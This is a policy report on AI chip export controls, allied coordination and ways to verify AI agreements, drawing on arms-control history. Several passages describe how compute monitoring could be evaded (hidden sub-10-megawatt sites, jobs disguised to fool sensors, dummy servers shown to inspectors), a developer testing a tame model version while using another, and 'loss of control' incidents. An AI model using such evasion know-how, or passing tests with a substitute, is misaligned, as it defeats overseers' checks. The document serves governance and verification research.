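Allies have a direct part in protecting model weights when a developer serves European or Asian customers from data centres in allied countries, because each data centre may hold a copy. A thief needs only one poorly secured site to steal the weights. Host governments could vet staff and warn the operator about foreign spies, but they would first need to agree with Washington on the level of protection.

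### What a lag of four to seven months means

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind America's in May. These are different gaps, but they are related because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier would handle tasks about 55% as long as frontier models can, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. The newest closed models have exceeded that trend, so the difference in ability may be larger.

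The lag between closed and open-weight models limits what any control on weights can achieve. Suppose an open-weight model will match a closed one six months after the closed model's release. A rival that steals the closed model on the day of release gains six months, while one that steals it five months later gains one. Even perfect security denies the rival no more than six months with any one model. But each new closed model renews the lead, so a developer that keeps its weights safe year after year can keep the rival about six months behind.

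The value of those months depends on how defenders use them. Nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most of the reported flaws that its models had found still had no known patch. An attacker with an open-weight model of similar ability could probably find many of them.

The controls also cause part of the lag. Developers who train on closed models' answers should fall further behind when they lose access to those models. The German Marshall Fund thinks Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, which fits this explanation because only vetted organisations could use that model. A shortage of chips would explain the continuing gap just as well.

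### Why chip controls need allies

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using Dutch machines and Japanese equipment and materials. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Each machine is about the size of a school bus, takes months to assemble and costs from $200 million to more than $400 million, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*.

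In October 2022, the United States introduced broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Japanese and Dutch companies could have taken some of the orders that American toolmakers had to refuse. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own restrictions in 2023. In October of that year, the United States extended its equipment controls, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

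The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give US allies 150 days to adopt stricter American limits on ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. After that, the United States would enforce its own limits on foreign companies. ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML's finance chief expects that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14–15%.

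Cutting off servicing would probably have more effect than blocking new sales. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough of these machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. By then, on AISI's measure, open-weight models would have overtaken today's frontier models. The bill could slow the training of later models but would do little about the dangers of current ones.

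The Dutch government has rejected the bill as a breach of sovereignty and prefers to decide on exports case by case. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise on 2 December. Congress is nevertheless adding it to the annual defence bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Dutch officials can fairly ask why ASML should give up customers while Nvidia still sells some advanced chips to China.

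### From country tiers to data-centre customers

In January 2025, President Biden's Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule to control where chips went worldwide. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them. Most other countries were limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with ways for trusted companies and governments to get more. Small orders, such as those from universities, needed no licence, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

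Ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were in the top tier, while the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were not. A company could therefore get chips for a data centre in Lyon more easily than for one in Warsaw, even though the EU is meant to be a single market, and the European Commission objected. An American technology trade group warned that the rule could fragment supply chains and was written with little regard for alliances, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

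According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule on 16 November 2026, when it issued a new one aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to such a company (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). If a data centre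 refuses to give information about its customers, the government presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

This threshold would do more to stop a company from training a frontier model on rented chips than to stop a hacker from running one. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation at which the January 2025 rule began to control a model's weights. Running a trained model takes far less computation. If each group of eight chips could process 2,000 tokens a second, an illustrative figure, 750 chips could process about 16 billion tokens a day, enough for 160 full-length attempts at AISI's simulated corporate network.

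A customer could also rent smaller amounts of computing capacity from several data centres. The rule adds together the capacity of linked sites, but sites that share no work or data appear to count separately. Training a large model across unconnected sites would be very difficult, but separate hacking agents could easily run on them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that they pose "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Katten, American companies operating there are exempt if they report monthly, which gives them an advantage over local competitors. Singapore had signed a declaration with Washington on protecting AI technology only the day before.

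### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

That declaration came out of Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration at the initiative's launch in December 2025, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the EU, Germany and the Netherlands among the members by late June 2026, but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes AI chips.

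The Dutch trade minister signed up to Pax Silica, a US chip pact, in the same week that his government was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). France was more hostile, reportedly describing the pact as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a Chinese state media article relaying a Euronews report. The European Commission stressed that the founding declaration was not legally binding.

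Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". Sensitive technologies include software and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Model weights seem to qualify, although the text does not mention them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and digital platforms.

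The signatories plan working groups on five subjects, including security and resilience. They have not agreed on a common list of controlled goods or binding export limits, and some EU members fear the American approach is too broad, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

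Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration within days, according to a Financial Times report relayed by UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. There seems to have been no announcement by early December that they had signed. For chip controls, the Netherlands' signature would matter more than the number of signatories, because ASML is based there.

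Members of Pax Silica also have reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety. Kazakhstan belongs both to Pax Silica and to the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July. Washington has its own trade truce with Beijing until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An ally that gives up sales to China at America's request therefore has to consider that Washington might later relax its own controls in return for a better trade deal.

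### CoCom, the pipeline and the propellers

For most of the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris around 1950 and lasted until 1994. Its members were most of the NATO countries and Japan, with Australia joining near the end. They kept lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and decided by consensus, but no treaty bound them, and each government issued its own licences.

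In 1982 the United States went beyond the export controls its allies had accepted. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The following June he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington penalised the companies that did. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November in return for little more than promises to work on a common policy, and the pipeline was carrying gas by 1984.

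The MATCH Act would put the same kind of pressure on ASML. Washington may have more leverage now, because ASML's machines contain American components and its largest customers depend on American technology. But the Dutch government could respond as Britain and France did, and ASML would then have to break either American or Dutch law.

The Toshiba–Kongsberg case shows how export controls can fail even when allies agree on them. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computerised controls. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, but Toshiba Machine got an export licence from Japanese officials by falsely describing the machines as a simpler model. The sale, worth about $17 million, became public only in 1987.

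American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to track. They were probably exaggerating, because the Soviet navy had begun to quiet its submarines before the machines arrived. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Congress later barred Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years. Japan hired more export inspectors and raised its penalties.

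Chip controls have the same weakness on a larger scale, because a false customer name in one country can defeat careful checks in all the others. American help with inspections in Malaysia or Singapore might therefore achieve more than another restriction on companies that already obey the rules. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia has said it will require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, so it may welcome such help.

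### How Wassenaar alarmed the defenders

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia. The members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and each then applies the lists through its own laws. They cannot veto one another's exports.

In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added export controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The definition covered software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and then either extracts data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

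This definition covered spyware, but it also covered much of what defenders do. Someone who finds a flaw often has to write an exploit to prove the flaw is real, then explain to the software's maker how it works. If the maker was in another country, that explanation could have needed an export licence. A company with security staff in several countries might have needed one for internal messages.

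The American government's version, proposed in May 2015, was stricter in some respects than the agreed text. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. Because of the legal risk, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers were to demonstrate new flaws. The government dropped the proposal and asked the other members to reopen the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to incidents. The American rules did not take effect until March 2022.

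It took four years to correct the definition, while open models currently trail closed ones on cyber tasks by about four to seven months. Governments could easily make the same mistake with AI. A control on any model that can write exploits would also cover the models that ENISA and CERT Polska use to find flaws. The Commerce Department stopped defenders as well as possible attackers when it cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

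### The case for a smaller group

Consensus becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each member independently has a 98% chance of accepting a proposed control, all six members of a small group will accept it about 89% of the time, but all 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement will accept it only about 43% of the time. The real odds are worse for any measure aimed at Russia, which is a member and can block it alone.

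The German Marshall Fund therefore proposes a coalition of the countries that control the essential steps in making AI. Several Wassenaar members, including Britain, France, Japan and the United States, have already set a precedent. As the arrangement became harder to update after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for all 42 members to agree.

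For chips, the group would need to include at least the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and probably Germany, which supplies the optics in ASML's machines. Taiwan does not belong to Wassenaar and is not on The National's June list of Pax Silica members, so the other governments would need a way to include it that does not depend on diplomatic recognition.

A small group also has disadvantages. The countries it leaves out host many of the data centres, and they may be less willing to enforce rules they did not help to write. The United States would have more influence in a group of six than in one of 42, which is part of what worries the Dutch. A smaller membership would not have prevented the pipeline dispute either, because Washington's quarrel was with its closest allies.

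A small group is still the better choice for controlling chipmaking equipment, because a few governments can make a control effective and a long delay can defeat it. The group would be more likely to last if members agreed on each restriction before any of them imposed it, and if those with little to lose helped compensate those with a lot to lose. If a servicing ban cut ASML's revenue by 14–15%, the loss would be €4.6–4.9 billion a year at 2025 levels, which is a lot for the Netherlands to give up for a common policy.

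For model weights, the group could exempt from the start any work on finding and fixing flaws, and lift a control when it no longer serves a purpose. The January 2025 rule, which did not cover open-weight models, was sensibly designed to stop controlling a closed model's weights once open-weight models had caught up.

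## What arms control teaches about checking compliance

A government that restrains its AI developers or gives up chip sales under an agreement will want to know that the other parties are complying. This checking, which diplomats call verification, has five stages: declaration, monitoring, inspection, judgement and response.

Suppose a country has promised to use its plutonium only to generate electricity. It declares how much it has and where, and cameras and seals record any movement between inspectors' visits. The inspectors weigh and sample the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. If that much is missing, the agency's experts must judge whether someone took it or the measurements were wrong. Other governments then decide how to respond.

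Judging compliance gets harder as the quantities grow. A large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error leaves 80 kilograms in doubt, enough for ten bombs.

### What inspectors could count under four treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked the material at sites a country had declared. Iraq passed these checks while running a secret weapons programme that became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) partly blame this failure on the mechanical focus on individual facilities. The IAEA now draws on a much wider range of information about each country, and since 1997 it has had broader access in countries that accept an additional protocol.

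In North Korea the inspectors did detect a problem, but other governments could not find a lasting response. In 1992 the inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a request to see two suspected waste sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. A deal with Washington froze its plutonium production for eight years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

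The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Missiles are large, come from few factories and are easy to count. Each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American launchers in Romania. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, but looking at a canister doesn't reveal a missile's range, and American officials did not attend. The United States left the treaty that August.

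Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. In 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that they had destroyed all of them. To uncover hidden stocks, the convention allows challenge inspections, in which any member can demand a visit at short notice to any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused government can cover sensitive equipment but cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the visit.

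No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. If inspectors find nothing, the government that demanded the inspection looks foolish, may have exposed its intelligence sources and can expect a demand in return. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons on civilians after joining. Members imposed a mild penalty in 2021, suspending Syria's voting rights.

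The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The germs and equipment used to make biological weapons also serve medicine, so there was little that inspectors could count to detect a violation. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could do little because complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. Governments later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

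### Visiting a sample of sites

Inspectors rarely have enough staff to visit every site. Suppose a country declares 40 data centres and is breaking a rule at two of them. If inspectors choose eight at random, the chance that they miss both is (32/40) × (31/39), or about 64%, so the chance that they visit at least one is about 36%.

| Sites visited out of 40 | Chance of visiting at least one of the two offenders |
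|---|---|
| 8 | 36% |
| 12 | 52% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 27 | 90% |

A fresh sample of eight each year would raise the chance to about 74% over three years, if the two sites kept breaking the rule. But inspectors also have to recognise a violation when they visit, and if they did so only half the time, the first-year chance would fall to about 19%. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of enriched uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

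These figures apply only to declared sites. If both offending sites are undeclared, inspectors would find neither, even if they visited all 40 on the list.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes hidden sites as the weakest point of any agreement that relies on controlling AI hardware. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) because the cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and none of the smaller ones. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

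The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, and spy agencies can probably detect smaller sites. Still, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months. A government willing to wait that long could therefore do a very large training run at a site near the limit of what satellites reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site with even more chips if the government tried to conceal it.

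### Five promises about AI

Some AI promises involve things that outsiders could count, as with missiles, while others look more like biology.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring large training runs | Chips, electricity and job records at declared sites | Undeclared sites and disguised jobs |
| Keeping weights secure | Limits on outgoing data, number of copies, results of test break-ins | A theft that left no trace |
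| Completing agreed tests | Test logs, and whether the tested model is the one in use | Other versions that the developer uses internally |
| Reporting incidents | The developer's logs against the victim's | Incidents that neither side noticed |
| Restraint in offensive hacking | Very little before an attack | Tools, targets and plans |

The IAEA's advisory reviews offer a less intrusive alternative to inspection that could be adapted to the security of AI model weights. Since 1995, the agency has sent experts, at a government's invitation, to review how well a country guards its nuclear material, and their reports normally stay confidential. Experts could similarly visit an AI developer and tell its partners whether its defences had improved, without revealing details that would help thieves.

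It is hard to check that a company has completed an agreed test, because it could test a tame version of its model and use another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the model inside a protected area of the chip during the test and afterwards, so that the chip can confirm that the weights are the same without revealing them. They warn that a well-funded state may be able to fake this confirmation on current chips.

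Courts may eventually provide some check on incident reports. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to produce records showing what it knew and when, but usually long after a warning would have helped.

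### Methods for checking data centres

Researchers have proposed many ways to check how a data centre uses its chips, but few have gone beyond a laboratory.

| Method | What it could show | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Which chips are at a declared site | American export officials already use them |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | A basic prototype works on H100s |
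| Re-running declared jobs | Whether the records are true | A proposal that needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Measuring current | Whether a chip's activity fits the declared job | Laboratory measurements |
| A meter or guard processor for each chip | What the chip computes | Designs, apparently without a working prototype |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks. Three use technology: the chips' own security features, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying make up the other three, which rely on people and need little preparation. A state that cheated could probably get round the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems, so an agreement made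 next year would have to depend mainly on the other three.

Computing records work like plutonium accounts. The operator lists every job, and the verifier re-runs a random selection to see whether the results match. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If the records left only 8% of that unexplained, the gap could hide a run of 10^26 operations.

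Outside measurements could narrow the gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a timestamped hash, or digital fingerprint, of all traffic in and out of the data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs fit that traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while it trained models, answered requests or did unrelated work. Some tests hid training inside work declared as answering requests. These measurements are a useful start, but a government trying to cheat would also design its jobs to fool the sensor.

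Chips could also report their own activity. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), H100s already contain counters for operations and power, which engineers could adapt, but an earlier assessment found no functional prototypes of the on-chip mechanisms that governance would need. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, which puts a second processor between the chip and the outside world. This processor would monitor everything entering or leaving the chip, and a sealed case would wipe the chip's secret keys if anyone tried to open it.

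Location signals are closer to use. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the owner may have delayed it. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could also answer from somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia is developing its own version, and in March a congressional committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

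On-site visits have the longest record, and cheats have had time to adapt. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of those they had shipped, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors could detect dummy servers by switching them on. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy. Export officials have not yet tried this.

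### Evaluators inside AI companies

These methods reveal little about how a developer trains its models or handles an incident. Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company, might reveal more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

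On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can redact passages in categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

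OpenAI followed on 16 November by announcing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

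Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer, and critics say he has not. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible partners but considers the promise unmet.

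Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. Governments can similarly reject individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran excluded several of the most experienced ones. The objection is therefore serious, but inspection can still be useful when the inspected party can veto individual inspectors.

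METR has shown that it will criticise a company that cooperates with it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in work separate from the embedded team's, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that full disclosure could give others a "roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

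Money can compromise an evaluator too. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and runs a joint business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Embedded evaluators tell the public more than it knew before, but their work does not yet amount to international verification. The companies invited them and can presumably end their access. A Chinese official would have little reason to trust a redacted report by Americans about an American company, and no Chinese developer appears to have a comparable scheme. More governments might trust a team that included a British or Singaporean member, if the US government allowed it.

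### Why cyber weapons and allies' secrets resist inspection

A large data centre is harder to hide than an exploit, because it needs as much electricity as a small town, while an exploit fits on a memory card. Destruction is also harder to verify for exploits than for missiles. The INF inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching it burn, but a spy service could delete an exploit in front of inspectors and still keep a copy elsewhere.

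Inspection can also destroy a cyber weapon, though it leaves a missile intact. A zero-day becomes nearly useless once the inspector's government tells the software's maker about it. Finding an AI agent that can break into networks would prove little about its owner's intentions, because defenders use the same agents to test their own systems. Running one also takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model, so a government could do it at a site too small for satellites to spot. Checking whether a government had kept a promise of restraint would therefore depend on victims noticing attacks and proving who carried them out.

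Friendly governments also dislike inspection. In the 1960s the United States pressed Israel to let American scientists visit its nuclear reactor at Dimona, and they went about once a year. The Israelis reportedly built a false control room and bricked up the lifts to an underground plant that separated plutonium. The visitors found no proof of a weapons programme, and the visits ended in 1969.

An allied inspector at an AI company might see unpatched flaws and unreleased research worth billions of dollars. An inspector at a spy service might learn which foreign networks the service had entered, possibly including those of the inspector's own country. Britain would probably refuse to let France count British exploits, even if both governments had kept their promises.

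From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists practised checking the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without letting the Norwegians learn its design. They built a device that measured an object's radiation and showed only whether the reading met agreed criteria. An AI version could run an agreed test on a model and release the score without revealing the weights. Both sides would have to examine the device closely, because the host would fear that it leaked secrets and the inspectors would fear that it gave false results.

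### Limited promises

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times). He is probably right, but governments have made useful agreements even when they could not check everything. By 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had argued for years about how many on-site inspections a full ban on nuclear tests would need. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. Underground tests continued, but much less radioactive fallout reached people.

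Checks can also deter a government from cheating without being certain to catch it. If the chance of exposure is 36%, a government can expect to lose by cheating once the penalty for exposure exceeds about 1.75 times the gain from getting away with it. At 74%, the penalty need only be about a third of the gain. This works only if other governments impose the penalty, which they did not manage to do with North Korea.

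A first AI agreement could require governments to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts, which satellites could help to check, and to let foreign observers watch agreed tests of the strongest models. It would leave out stocks of offensive tools, since nobody could count them. Some cheats would build at 9 megawatts to avoid declaring a site, just as countries moved nuclear tests underground after the 1963 treaty. But splitting a large training run among several small sites would make it slower and more expensive, and more people would know about it and might talk.

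## Why strained alliances make coordination harder

Allies should find it easier than rivals to keep promises about AI, because they already share secrets, train together and know whom to call. But in 2025 and 2026 the United States quarrelled with many of its closest partners over tariffs, Greenland, military spending, European internet law and a war with Iran.

These quarrels affect cyber cooperation in five ways. Allied governments fear that the United States will withdraw its technology or use it as leverage. Their intelligence services hold back information that might leak or be misused. Disputes over trade and territory carry over into security work, and disagreement over regulation makes common rules harder to write. Governments also spend money on national systems that duplicate an ally's, in case they lose access to the ally's system.

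### Access as leverage

A government may cut off an ally because it is worried about safety or because it wants something in return. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks like a safety measure, since Washington made no public demands of its allies before lifting it. But Europeans had already seen an ally use leverage.

In March 2025, after a row at the White House between President Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It resumed about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. That May, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account because of American sanctions. The court's dispute was with Washington, over its attempt to arrest Israeli leaders, but the email account was subject to American law. Microsoft said it had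 never cut off the court itself, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

Even enthusiastic customers now plan for interruptions to AI tools. On 18 November 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its work on NATO's networks, the alliance held its annual cyber defence conference. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the NATO official responsible for cyber matters, spoke of the need to withstand disruption to AI tools. He may have had Washington in mind, but a cyberattack could cause the same disruption.

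The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move its national security data gradually onto European systems while commercial users stay with American technology. If that happens, European businesses may be able to search their code for flaws with the strongest American models, while the ministries that foreign spies most want to break into may have to use weaker tools than some of their attackers use.

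### Intelligence that might leak

Spy services usually share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. The sender cannot enforce that condition, so it has to trust the other service to be disciplined, and trust the politicians who oversee that service. A leak can easily make cyber intelligence useless. If hackers learn that a warning has named one of their servers, they will move to another, and they may work out how the sender was watching them.

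Dutch intelligence has given the Americans valuable help of this kind. In 2014 it got inside the network of a Russian hacking group and, according to later Dutch press reports, warned Washington that the group was breaking into the State Department. In April 2025 the Dutch services had not scaled down their cooperation despite worries about the Trump administration, according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). But by October the heads of both services had told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they now decided case by case what to share. The military intelligence chief, Peter Reesink, said, "we sometimes don't tell things anymore". DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) lists the politicisation of intelligence and possible human rights violations as their reasons.

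The change has limits. In April 2026 Reesink still described the relationship with the United States as strong, although he said European agencies wanted to depend less on "unpredictable" politics in Washington (The Straits Times' *Europe should focus on own security as global threats mount*). Nobody outside the services can measure the loss. If the services still share 90 of every 100 reports but withhold the ten most sensitive, the Americans may lose far more than a tenth of the value.

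Other allies have similar worries. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed plans to strike Yemen in a group chat that accidentally included a journalist. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure*, an opinion article, adds that the administration has removed the NSA's director, deputy director and chief data scientist. It reports that Britain, Canada and Colombia may have limited what they share about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, because they believe American strikes on the boats break international law. European governments are uneasy about a pending American bill that would require intelligence sharing with Israel, because Israel might use their information to choose targets.

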